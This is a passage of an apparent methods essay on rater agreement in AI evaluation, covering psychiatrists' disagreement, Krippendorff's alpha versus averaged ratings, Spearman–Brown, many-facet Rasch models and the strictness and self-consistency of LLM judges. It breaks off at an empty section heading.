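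The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement over boundaries. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that recommends a psychiatrist, offers no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C may have given 2s by reading "no disclaimer" literally, and A may have given 4s because the responses recommended professional care. The two psychiatrists described real differences in what they wanted from an AI, but they also had to decide how to score responses the rubric didn't cover. Some of their disagreement may be what *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* calls resolvable.

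The psychiatrists' explanations are also limited because the interviews came after the ratings, and the interview guide included a question about why a psychiatrist's scores differed from the others'. Jafari and colleagues then analyzed the transcripts to explain the statistical patterns. They could not test whether two psychiatrists with the same clinical approach would give similar scores, because each of the three raters had a different one. A stronger test would record each rater's approach first and use it to predict scores on new responses.

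*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows how unreliable such explanations can be. Fifty crowd workers compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. In 200 trials, the researchers swapped the chosen response for the other one before asking about the choice, and some workers justified the response they had not chosen. Others did not report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations still carried information about it. Psychiatrists discussing their own specialty probably have firmer opinions than crowd workers comparing unfamiliar texts, but they too can give convincing reasons that did not determine their scores.

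A systematic pattern does not prove that raters hold considered values, either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback on AI and found that annotators' inconsistency systematically pushed ratings in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They argue that researchers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. The obvious check here would be to have the psychiatrists score some of the responses again.

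### The authors' replies

Jafari and colleagues anticipate the objection that more calibration or discussion would have brought the psychiatrists together, and they give three replies.

The first concern is that the psychiatrists had already practiced with the rubric for 90 minutes, and that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgment. This is reasonable, since raters who talk until they agree no longer give independent opinions. But the psychiatrists evidently did not settle during calibration how to rate a response that recommends professional help without a disclaimer, and a group can agree on that without giving up its clinical views.

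Their second reply is that the interviews revealed different professional approaches but no misunderstanding of the task. To agree about boundaries, one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible position. This is convincing for the boundaries item, because A and C stated conflicting requirements for it. The quotations are weaker evidence for items such as relevance and correctness, where agreement was also poor.

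Finally, they argue that discussion can reveal a correct answer only if there is one. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is a reason not to treat any one psychiatrist's scores as the truth, but it doesn't show that the scores reflect a stable standard, because a rater can be inconsistent even when a question has no correct answer.

Jafari and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call the study an existence proof that other panels need to replicate. They note that all three psychiatrists trained in the United States, that the rubric is new, and that they could not measure how consistent each psychiatrist was over time. They also accept that better calibration might address some of the remaining differences, which is more cautious than their conclusion that calibration could not resolve the disagreement.

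The number of raters matters particularly for a claim about professional approaches, because three psychiatrists can show that their profession contains more than one standard, but not how many it contains or how common each is. Perspectivist researchers often collect labels from many annotators or model each annotator separately, as *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes.

Researchers in the same field have explained similar results differently. For the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), licensed clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide. Pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings 36 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the item. The paper attributes this partly to the clinicians' limited training on the rubric. The follow-up, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), used clinicians' independent ratings to establish a consensus against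 which to compare an LLM judge. This approach assumes that clinicians share a standard that a good procedure can recover, whereas Jafari and colleagues doubt that one exists. Low agreement on a first attempt is compatible with both positions.

### Color thresholds, a question about the rater

Evaluators should sometimes expect low agreement because the question is about the rater. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed 173 people partly colored line drawings. For each of 90 drawings, participants chose whether the object was white, the added color or a third color not in the image. They also used a slider to state what percentage of an object's pixels must be colored before they would personally call it that color.

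The stated thresholds varied widely. Participants who answered the slider question before seeing the drawings averaged 60 percent (SD = 23 points), and those who answered it afterward averaged 52 percent (SD = 21). The researchers measured agreement on the thresholds within groups of people who had seen the same set of drawings, and found a one-rater ICC of −.079 and a Krippendorff's alpha of .063.

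Nemitz and colleagues expected this result, because the slider recorded a personal criterion that had no correct value. The design also made it almost unavoidable, because the question was the same for every set of drawings and asked about "any object", which gave people little reason to state different thresholds for different sets. Both coefficients would have been near zero even if everyone had answered between 50 and 52 percent, so the evidence that people had different standards is the standard deviations of more than 20 points.

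Participants judged more consistently than their stated thresholds suggested. When half of an object was colored, only about 30 percent of judgments matched the participant's stated threshold. But at every level of coloring, more than 80 percent matched thresholds that the researchers inferred from the judgments themselves. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers checked the thresholds against the same judgments they used to infer them. The inferred thresholds averaged 33 percent for people who answered the slider question first and 26 percent for those who answered it last, about half the values they stated. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of an image is colored.

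For the psychiatrists' interviews, this means raters can judge by a fairly consistent standard and still describe it inaccurately. The standard can also shift with the procedure. When people were asked for their threshold first, they stated values eight points higher and then required more color before they named it. A difference between two raters may therefore come partly from the order of the questions and partly from what each rater values.

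A person who requires 60 percent coverage and one who requires 30 percent would label many drawings differently, even if they ranked them identically from least to most red. Raters A and C may have differed over boundaries in a similar way. Raters should agree on whether a response tells the user that it comes from an AI, because that is a fact about the response. But the number of points to deduct for leaving this out depends on the psychiatrist, and the boundaries item combined the fact and the deduction in a single score.

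## The dispute over discarding the ratings or averaging them

Whatever causes low agreement, evaluators have to decide whether to use the ratings. Krippendorff would reject them, because another group of raters would probably have produced different ones. Many AI researchers average several raters' scores for each response, since an average can be reliable even when individual raters hardly agree. Both sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about whether the reliability of a single rater or of the whole panel matters.

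### Krippendorff's case for discarding them

In content analysis, it shouldn't matter who codes a text. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff wants coders to be "freely replaceable", meaning that anyone with ordinary qualifications and the same written instructions should produce the same codes. Hayes and Krippendorff build this idea into their criteria for a good agreement coefficient by requiring that its value not depend on how many observers took part or who they were.

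The focus on single raters comes from the way researchers usually work. They often have several people code a random sample of the texts to test reliability, and then have one person code each of the remaining texts. Most texts in the final data therefore have only one rating, so there is nothing to average. If Krippendorff's alpha is low on the sample, any analysis of the full set will partly reflect who happened to code which text. Under the rule in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, researchers should not draw even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below .667.

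Raters who agree more often than chance would predict can still fall far short of this standard. Hayes and Krippendorff call the test against chance irrelevant, because the question is how far the data fall below perfect reliability. For example, the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries had a one-rater ICC of .087, which was clearly above zero, but more than 90 percent of the variance in single scores did not come from shared views of the responses.

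Cronbach's alpha also cannot substitute for a measure of agreement. In *Reliability in Content Analysis*, Krippendorff (2004) responded to a survey of 200 content analyses by comparing common beliefs about seven coefficients with how they behave. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) rejected Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement because its values have no fixed meaning on that scale. Even when each column of the data is a rater, alpha can be 1.00 when two raters never give the same score.

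Krippendorff also warns against raising agreement through discussion. Coders who settle their uncertainties by consensus will agree more often, but a new group with only the written instructions may not. If an evaluator calculates agreement after raters have resolved their differences, the result measures how well the discussion worked.

### Objections to a fixed cut-off

There is a stronger case for measuring agreement than for requiring any particular minimum. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) point out that computational linguists use coded data very differently from the content analysts of the 1970s. A threshold meant to protect correlations between coded variables has no obvious meaning for someone testing a chatbot.

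Hayes and Krippendorff do not insist on one minimum either, and say that the choice of cut-off depends on the research problem. The alpha for their newspaper ratings is very probably below the upper cut-off, but there is only a .04 percent chance that it is also below the lower one. Textbooks can apply a cut-off less flexibly. In a worked example, *Inter-Coder Agreement* obtains a Krippendorff's alpha of .634 and notes that it falls short of .667, although nothing about the data changes at that value.

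Fixed cut-offs are hardest to defend for subjective questions. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, give emotion and toxicity ratings as examples of tasks on which individual raters seldom agree closely. Raters may tend to agree that one comment is more toxic than another, yet differ so much individually that a cut-off would exclude the data. Wong and Paritosh suggest the more direct test of repeating the whole exercise with new raters and comparing the combined scores. This applies Krippendorff's question of whether observers are replaceable to panels instead of individuals.

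### k-rater reliability

Wong and Paritosh tried this on WordSim-353, a dataset of 353 word pairs that researchers use to test whether software can judge similarity of meaning. In the original study, the same 13 people rated every pair from 1 to 10, and later researchers have used only each pair's mean rating. Wong and Paritosh ran the task twice more with crowd workers, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time.

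When they took one rating per pair from each new run, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was .574, which is below even the lower cut-off. When they averaged all 13 ratings per pair, alpha was .940. They call the second figure k-rater reliability, where k is the number of ratings behind each combined score.

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the reliability of averaged ratings without repeating the study. For the original WordSim ratings, the ICC was .590 for one rater and .950 for the mean of 13. Resampling the existing ratings gave almost the same result for the mean, .953. But the ICC works only for averages of numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on categories, such as safe and unsafe.

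They recommend publishing both figures, because the one-rater value describes the labeling process and the k-rater value describes the data people then use. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to averages. WordSim is also a fairly easy case, since its one-rater reliability was more than ten times that of the exercise-plan ratings.

### How many raters an average needs

The Spearman–Brown formula follows from a simple model in which each score is the sum of a part that all raters share and an error that is independent from rater to rater. If a single score has a total variance of 1 and the shared part contributes s of it, the error has variance 1 − s.

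Averaging n raters leaves the common part as it was, so its variance is still s. Independent errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is (1 − s)/n. The reliability of the average is the common variance divided by the total:

Reliability of the mean = s / (s + (1 − s)/n) = n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

Solving for n gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

n = R × (1 − s) / (s × (1 − R))

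For a target of .80, this simplifies to 4 × (1 − s)/s. The table rounds up to whole raters.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters for .667 | Raters for .80 | Raters for .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| .30 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| .10 | 18 | 36 | 81 |
| .05 | 38 | 76 | 171 |
| .03 | 65 | 130 | 291 |

Averaging needs few raters to be reliable when single raters agree moderately, and very many when they hardly agree. The exercise study had three experts and a one-rater ICC of about .05, so it would have needed 76 experts to reach a reliability of .80. That figure is only a rough guess, because the 95 percent interval for the one-rater ICC ran from −.09 to .24. At the upper end, 13 experts would be enough, but if the true value is zero, adding experts would not make the average reliable.

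The model also treats everything that raters do not share as error. The 1 − s term includes both lapses of attention and firm professional convictions, and the formula assumes that both will cancel out when the ratings are averaged.

### Search results, surgical advice and eye disease

Averaging worked well in a recent test of search software. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, 2026) developed a way of using LLM judges to evaluate rerankers, which are programs that order search results. To check it against human opinion, they had 46 annotators grade 2,268 documents for relevance from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha for a single grade was .571. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that this is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, so they used the mean of at least three annotators' grades, which had a reliability of .802.

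The second figure, .802, is an ICC rather than Krippendorff's alpha, but it is consistent with the first, because applying the Spearman–Brown formula to .571 gives .80 for the average of three raters. The interval around .802 runs from .778 to .823, so the reliability of the averages is about at Krippendorff's upper cut-off of .80, if that cut-off applies to averages at all.

Schmidt and colleagues also used majority verdicts. Three annotators graded the documents in two rerankers' top-five lists, and the reranker that more of them favored won the contest. Pairs of annotators favored the same reranker 72.1 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was .421. How much a majority improves on this depends on where the disagreements lie:

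- If every annotator had an 83 percent chance of picking the better reranker in every contest, two separate panels of three would reach the same verdict about 86 percent of the time.
- If annotators all agreed in 44 percent of contests and tossed a coin in the rest, two panels would reach the same verdict only 72 percent of the time, no more often than two individuals.

Both assumptions produce the same agreement between pairs of annotators. This is why a single coefficient cannot reveal how reliable a majority vote is.

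A panel's reliability figures can also be high while the agreement among its raters remains unclear. In *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o ...* (Hany, Zidan and colleagues, 2026), 93 surgeons from 49 countries used a scale from 0 to 3 to score three models' answers to 30 questions about weight-loss surgery. The average-measures ICC was .889 for Gemini, .929 for ChatGPT and .942 for DeepSeek. Cronbach's alpha was between .928 and .960. Hany and colleagues interpret these values as good to excellent agreement across the panel.

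If the 93 surgeons were the columns in this calculation, running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives an ICC of only .08 to .15 for one surgeon. But each answer received a single score, so the columns could also have been the 30 questions, with one row per surgeon. The degrees of freedom in the study's comparison of the models imply that the comparison used one row per surgeon, and the researchers may have used the same file for both analyses.

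If the questions were in the columns, high coefficients would instead show that surgeons who scored one answer generously also scored the others generously. Between 21 and 35 percent of the variance in single scores would then come from differences in strictness, which is evidence against agreement. Hany and colleagues describe the ICC as applying to the full panel, which favors the first layout, but they do not say which one they used. The estimate of .08 to .15 therefore depends on the first layout being correct.

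The same ambiguity affects *ChatGPT-4 for addressing patient-centred frequently asked questions in age-related macular degeneration* (Wang, Ie and colleagues, 2025). Five optometrists and five ophthalmologists rated ChatGPT's answers to 37 questions about this eye disease from 1 to 5 on coherency, factuality, comprehensiveness and safety. Fleiss' kappa was between .351 and .409, and Cronbach's alpha was between .911 and .958.

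Each criterion has its own Cronbach's alpha, so the four criteria cannot have been the columns, although this looks like another case of high internal consistency and lower agreement. Wang and colleagues say they used the coefficient to assess the reliability of the questions, which suggests that the 37 questions were the columns and the ten experts the rows. The high values would then again reflect differences in how strict the experts were. If the experts were the columns, the values would convert to a consistency ICC of .51 to .70 for one expert. Under either layout, the values don't measure whether an expert who scored an answer high on coherency also scored it high on safety.

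Fleiss' kappa also treats ratings one point apart as full disagreement. When Wang and colleagues merged the five points into disagree, neutral and agree, kappa rose to between .560 and .831.

### Single ratings and small panels

Averaging does not help when people use ratings one at a time. If a company removes a chatbot's answer because one reviewer called it harmful, the relevant reliability is that of one reviewer, even if the mean of 50 reviewers would have been reliable. The same holds when developers collect one rating for each of thousands of training examples. Random errors may partly cancel across the examples, but if each rater handles a different kind of material, a model trained on the labels can learn the raters' habits as if they were properties of the material.

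Researchers sometimes measure reliability on a larger panel than the one that produces the main ratings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive framework for legal dispute analysis integrating prompt engineering*, drew on ten lawyers, law professors and judges. On 30 calibration samples, the ICC for the mean of all ten was .96, but the main protocol required only three or more experts per sample. An ICC of .96 for ten experts implies .71 for one and .88 for the mean of three, which is still good because the experts agreed well individually. If the one-rater ICC were .20, going from ten raters to three would lower the reliability of the mean from .71 to .43.

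Evaluations of AI responses often use three raters, which is enough only when individual raters already agree quite closely. For the average of three ratings to reach a reliability of .80, the reliability of a single rater must be at least .57.

### Averages that no rater gave

Even a large panel can produce a misleading average if its members apply different standards. In the earlier example, some raters care only about caution and others only about warmth. If each group makes up half of a large population, a cautious but cold response gets a 5 from one half and a 1 from the other, for an average of about 3. A warm but careless response also averages about 3. The two responses therefore appear equally good, although no rater gave either one a 3 or considered them equal.

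These averages would still be highly reliable. Two raters drawn at random share a priority half the time, so if all four kinds of response are equally common, the reliability is .50 for one rater and .91 for the mean of ten. A second panel of ten from the same population would give much the same averages, including the 3s.

Changing the population of raters would also change the ranking. If 70 percent of the raters cared about caution, the cautious but cold response would average 3.8 and the warm but careless one 2.2. If 70 percent cared about warmth instead, the two scores would swap. Because the average depends on the mix of raters, an evaluator has to decide whose opinions to include before deciding how many raters to hire. Jafari and colleagues raise a similar objection to averaging their psychiatrists' scores.

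The macular-degeneration ratings show a mild version of this problem. The optometrists gave significantly lower scores than the ophthalmologists for factuality and comprehensiveness. On these two criteria, 57 and 62 percent of the answers averaged below 4 ("agree"). Both percentages depend on the panel's even split between the professions. They would probably have been higher with a panel of ten optometrists, and adding 50 experts in the same proportions would not have removed this dependence.

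Krippendorff requires the number of coders to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand the results, and he warns that two may not be enough. Replaceable raters therefore need not have identical backgrounds. But he expects written instructions to lead diverse coders to the same codes, whereas researchers who average ratings accept that raters will differ and report the mean.

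### Ranking systems and scoring single responses

An average with a reliability of .80 may still be too imprecise for judging individual responses. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two separate panels with this reliability will agree on which of two random responses is better about 80 percent of the time. Two single raters with a reliability of .05 will agree about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Adding raters can separate responses of nearly equal quality, but the difference may be too small to matter.

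Comparing two AI systems is much easier than judging a single response because the evaluator averages over responses as well as raters. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of .05, and one system is .3 points better on average. If each system produces 400 responses and a different person scores each one, the standard error of the difference is only .07 points. The evaluator can be confident about which system scores higher, even though almost no individual score is informative.

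The search study uses its human verdicts in this way. In 185 contests, exactly one of two metrics favored the same reranker as the annotators. That metric was the new one in 72.4 percent of these contests, compared with about 53 percent expected by chance. Random mistakes by the annotators would pull the result toward the chance level, so such mistakes cannot explain the new metric's advantage.

Rating far more responses does not help if the same few people score everything and have personal preferences between the systems. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, but raters' preferences for one or the other have a standard deviation of .5 points. The average preference of three raters then has a standard deviation of .29 points, whether they read 40 responses or 4,000. With 4,000 responses, the measured gap between the systems would look precise, but it would reflect these three raters'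 preferences.

Hany and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they had 93 surgeons. DeepSeek's answers averaged 2.44, ChatGPT's 1.79 and Gemini's 1.63. DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT had a 95 percent interval from .54 to .76 points. Every surgeon scored all three models, so a strict surgeon lowered all three averages and had little effect on that lead. The surgeons' preference for DeepSeek on these questions is therefore well established, even if the one-rater ICC for individual answers was as low as .08. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of surgeons. Each model answered the same 30 questions once, and a different set of questions could change DeepSeek's lead by more than the interval suggests.

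## Telling strictness, disagreement over particular responses and noise apart

Whether it makes sense to average ratings depends on how much of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness, how much from noise and how much from stable differences of opinion about particular responses. The competing explanations of low agreement also predict different mixtures of these causes. If raters score the same responses again, disagreements caused by different professional standards should recur, while those caused by hesitation between a 4 and a 5 for nearly identical responses should change.

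### Complete tables and repeated ratings

Suppose Raters A and B score the same four responses twice, a few weeks apart. Each row below has a different cause of disagreement.

| Cause | A, round 1 | B, round 1 | A, round 2 | B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Stable disagreement | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 3 |
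| Noise | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 4, 1 |

Krippendorff's alpha is −.17 in both rounds of every row because all the rows contain the same pairs of scores (5 and 3, 4 and 2 twice, 3 and 1) and the formula ignores which rater gave the higher score.

One round is enough to identify strictness, because A is 2 points above B on every response. This works only because both raters scored all four responses. If A had scored only Responses 1 and 2, and B only Responses 3 and 4, the gap between their averages could come from the raters or from the responses.

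Stable disagreement cannot be distinguished from noise in one round, since the first-round scores in those two rows are identical. In the second round, the raters with stable opinions repeat their scores, while the noisy raters change theirs. The noisy raters' average scores over both rounds match exactly, at 4, 3, 3 and 2, while those of the raters with stable opinions still differ by 2 points on every response.

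A statistical model can estimate strictness even when raters score only some of the same responses, as in the conversational-recommender study, though less precisely than when every rater scores everything. Separating disagreement over particular responses from noise requires raters to score the same response more than once, and neither the exercise-plan study nor the psychiatrist study collected such repeated ratings.

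Qiu and colleagues collected some repeat ratings in their experiment on how similar pairs of AI responses are. Three people rated each pair, and the raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order.

| | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha between raters | .373 | .329 | .606 |
| Rank correlation between two raters | .467 | .445 | .688 |
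| Two raters within one point | 78.1% | 81.5% | 84.1% |
| Same rater, identical score on repeat | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Same rater, within one point on repeat | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

For similarity of meaning, two raters were at least 2 points apart in 18.5 percent of comparisons, so the average squared difference between them was at least .74. When a rater repeated a rating, the average squared change was only .21. If the repeats are typical, noise accounts for at most about 28 percent of the disagreement. Strictness cannot account for most of the rest, because one rater scoring lower by a constant amount would not reduce the rank correlation, which was only .445. The raters apparently had stable, differing opinions about particular pairs. The evidence is thin, with 24 repeats per question, and it concerns similarity rather than quality.

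### The many-facet Rasch model

When strictness is the problem, the standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model. John Michael Linacre published it in 1989 as an extension of a model for test scores by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It describes the choice between two neighboring scores, k and k − 1:

log (probability of k / probability of k − 1) = response quality − item difficulty − rater strictness − threshold for k

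The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the higher score is than the lower one. The threshold lets some steps on the scale be harder to reach than others. Software estimates all the values together from all the ratings.

Take a response with a quality of 1.0, an item with a difficulty of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 for a score of 4. Rater A is lenient, with a strictness of −1.0, and Rater B is stricter, at 0.5. The log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are:

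- Rater A: 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0
- Rater B: 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5

Turning the logarithms back into odds, A is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, and B is only 0.6 times as likely. If the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, repeating the calculation at each step gives the probability of every score:

| Score | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
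| 2 | 2% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 40% |
| 4 | 41% | 24% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| Expected score | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The quality of the response is the same in both columns. An agreement coefficient would count the 1.2-point gap as disagreement, whereas the model attributes it to the raters and removes it from the estimate of quality. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) concludes that raters need not give the same score, as long as each interprets the items consistently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply this approach to human ratings used to evaluate AI.

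The model cannot correct for raters who order the responses differently, because it has no term for one rater's opinion of one response. In the stable-disagreement row of the earlier table, A and B both average 3, so the model would estimate that they are equally strict and leave their ratings unchanged. It would then produce an order that neither rater chose, with Response 1 first, Responses 2 and 3 tied, and Response 4 last.

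Adding a term for every combination of rater and response would not help, because the model could then reproduce any scores and its estimate of quality would be little more than an average. The model can, however, flag raters whose scores depart from its predictions. This is how 12 raters were selected from the panel of 80 for the student essays. Dropping the flagged raters raises agreement, but it removes people with unusual standards along with careless ones.

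High internal consistency can also make the model's margins of error too small. The model assumes that a rater's scores on different items are independent once it has accounted for quality, difficulty, strictness and thresholds. This assumption fails when a rater's private impression of a response affects all ten items, because the model then counts ten versions of one opinion as ten pieces of evidence.

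### LLM judges scoring human writing

Researchers can ask LLM judges to score thousands of texts several times each, which is rarely practical with people. The largest example is a preregistered audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which LLMs rated student essays rather than AI outputs. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five criteria that add up to a total from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay it was given at least three times.

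The judges differed greatly in strictness. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. All 12 judges' scores still correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, because constant gaps don't affect a correlation. On the English essays, the spread among judges was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while the two trained human raters were only about 1 percent apart. A range over 11 judges is bound to be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' strictness was also 8 to 15 times as large as the one implied by the human pair.

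Because the table is complete and has repeats, Sunkavalli could separate the sources of variance in the total scores:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their prompts | 60.2% |
| Judge strictness | 16.7% |
| Judge's opinion of particular essays | 14.3% |
| Judge's strictness on particular prompts | 1.0% |
| Noise between runs | 7.8% |

The one-judge ICC is .60 for a single uncorrected run. Correcting for differences in strictness raises it to .72, and also averaging three runs raises it to .77. Without any noise, it would be .80. The remaining gap between .80 and 1 comes from judges who rate particular essays or prompts differently, which neither remedy affects.

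Sunkavalli also tested a correction, using 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's offset. The typical error against the human scores on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. The correction assumes that a judge is equally strict at every level of quality, which did not hold for every English essay set. Judges were more severe on better essays in two of the four sets, less severe on them in one, and showed no such pattern in the other. An offset can also go out of date when the model is updated. Five comparisons between older and newer model versions showed shifts of 19 to 133 points.

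In the audit, Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after subtracting what the Rasch model explained. The average was .26 for the LLM judges on the Portuguese essays and .15 for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The difference narrowly met the preregistered criterion for greater halo in LLM judges, but the two groups scored different essays on different criteria, which may account for some of it.

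When the judges scored the English essays on the same criteria as the humans, the result reversed, and the judges' values were lower than the humans'. The judges' median was .19 on one set, where the human raters had values of .36 and .47, and .37 on the other, where the human raters had .53 and .59. The human values had risen only because Sunkavalli fitted the model to judges and humans together, so he considers the question unresolved. Halo estimates of this kind are hard to compare across studies if the same people's scores can give such different values.

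The reliability projections concern a narrower question, which is how closely a judge would reproduce its own scores. The formula is:

Dependability for k runs = essay variance / (essay variance + variance between runs / k)

Nine judges reached a dependability of .80 with one run and the other three with two. The formula leaves out strictness and a judge's unusual opinions, so a judge can have a dependability near 1 and still be 189 points too severe. Sunkavalli compared the judges' errors with the differences between the two trained human raters, and the best judge's errors were smaller on only one of the four English essay sets. Averaging more runs would make the scores more stable but would not bring them closer to the human scores.

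An earlier comparison of human and AI essay raters seems to contradict the result on strictness. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had 30 American college students write two stories and two emails in Chinese for an experimental version of the AP Chinese exam. Two trained people and seven AI models scored all 120 texts. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for the human raters and .71 for the AI raters. Recalculating from the published variance components gives the same .81 for the human raters but about .68 for the AI raters, which is still lower.

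The components for the overall scores show where the gap comes from:

| Source | Humans, stories | AI, stories | Humans, emails | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General strictness | .091 | .036 | .096 | .000 |
| Strictness on one task | .000 | .070 | .004 | .188 |
| Rater's opinion of a student | .059 | .094 | .054 | .021 |
| Rater's opinion of one text, plus noise | .068 | .311 | .088 | .396 |

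The AI raters differed less in general strictness, as Song and colleagues point out, but their strictness depended more on the task. Adding the first two rows gives .106 and .188 for the AI raters, against .091 and .100 for the humans, so on any one task the AI raters differed in strictness at least as much as the humans did. The models had also received scored sample texts before they began, which may have made them more alike than the judges in Sunkavalli's audit. Two human raters are too few for a good estimate of how much human strictness varies.

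The generalizability coefficient excludes differences in strictness, so they can't explain the gap between .81 and .71. Most of the gap comes from the last row, where the AI values are more than four times the human ones. Each rater scored each text only once, so this row combines stable opinions with noise. The AI models may have disagreed about which texts were good, or each might have given different scores if asked again.

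In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the Rasch model to compare LLMs with human raters of social media comments. Thousands of people had already rated these comments on ten items, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. Higher scores mean more hateful content, so a rater with low strictness in the model's sense readily labels comments as hateful. The researchers fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the strictness of nine LLMs on 70 comments.

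All nine models fell below the median human rater, from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers about the same comment were about three times GPT-5.4's. Strictness also depended on question order. When the researchers reversed it, four of the models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answer.

Adding a term for each combination of model and item showed that each model's strictness varied by item. All nine LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall strictness predicted, but they were mostly more reluctant than predicted to label comments as involving dehumanization, violence or genocide. For example, 65 percent of human raters said that one comment dehumanized its target, compared with 22 percent of the LLMs.

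Agreement coefficients would not have revealed this, because a tendency that all raters share does not make them disagree. Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was higher among the LLMs than among the human raters on nine of the ten items, and the LLMs' alpha for the hate speech label was .861. Sachdeva and Boudol collected only one run per comment, so their results also cannot separate stable opinions from noise.

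### LLM judges scoring AI output

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges decide whether 141 responses from four AI models were safe. Each judge rated every response eight times under each of five wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, their disagreement over particular responses for 16.7 percent, and noise between repeats for less than 0.5 percent.

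These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score, not in single verdicts. The average covers thousands of runs, so most of the noise cancels out. Messing notes that noise was a large component for individual responses. His result is good evidence that adding judges improves a benchmark average more than adding repeats does, but it doesn't mean a judge will give the same verdict twice.

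In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested how well LLM judges agree with themselves. They ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same instructions and settings, then calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each judge's own runs. In one task, the judges labeled machine-written summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie.

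| Judge | Summaries, with itself | Conversations, with itself | Conversations, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .326 | .265 | .239 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | .628 | .507 | .385 |
| Qwen3 32B | .788 | .563 | .426 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of the conversations. Noise this large limits how closely a judge can agree with anyone else. For numerical scores, a judge whose runs correlate at .265 can correlate with any outside standard at no more than about .51, the square root of .265. People did not agree closely on the conversations either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .478. The benchmarks contain no repeat ratings by people, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement was noise.

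Taking the majority of three runs improved the judges' accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 3 percentage points. Turning off random sampling, so that a judge always gives the same answer, made accuracy slightly lower than in an average run. Doing so removes the visible noise by fixing one answer, which may be unlucky.

These judges are older and smaller than today's leading models, and Sunkavalli's newer judges were much more consistent with themselves, although on a different task. Newer studies still find that LLM judges agree with themselves more than with one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges matched their own earlier verdicts 86 percent of the time and other judges' verdicts 76 percent of the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports how often a judge repeats its score separately from how well the score matches human ratings.

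### Internal consistency over repeated runs

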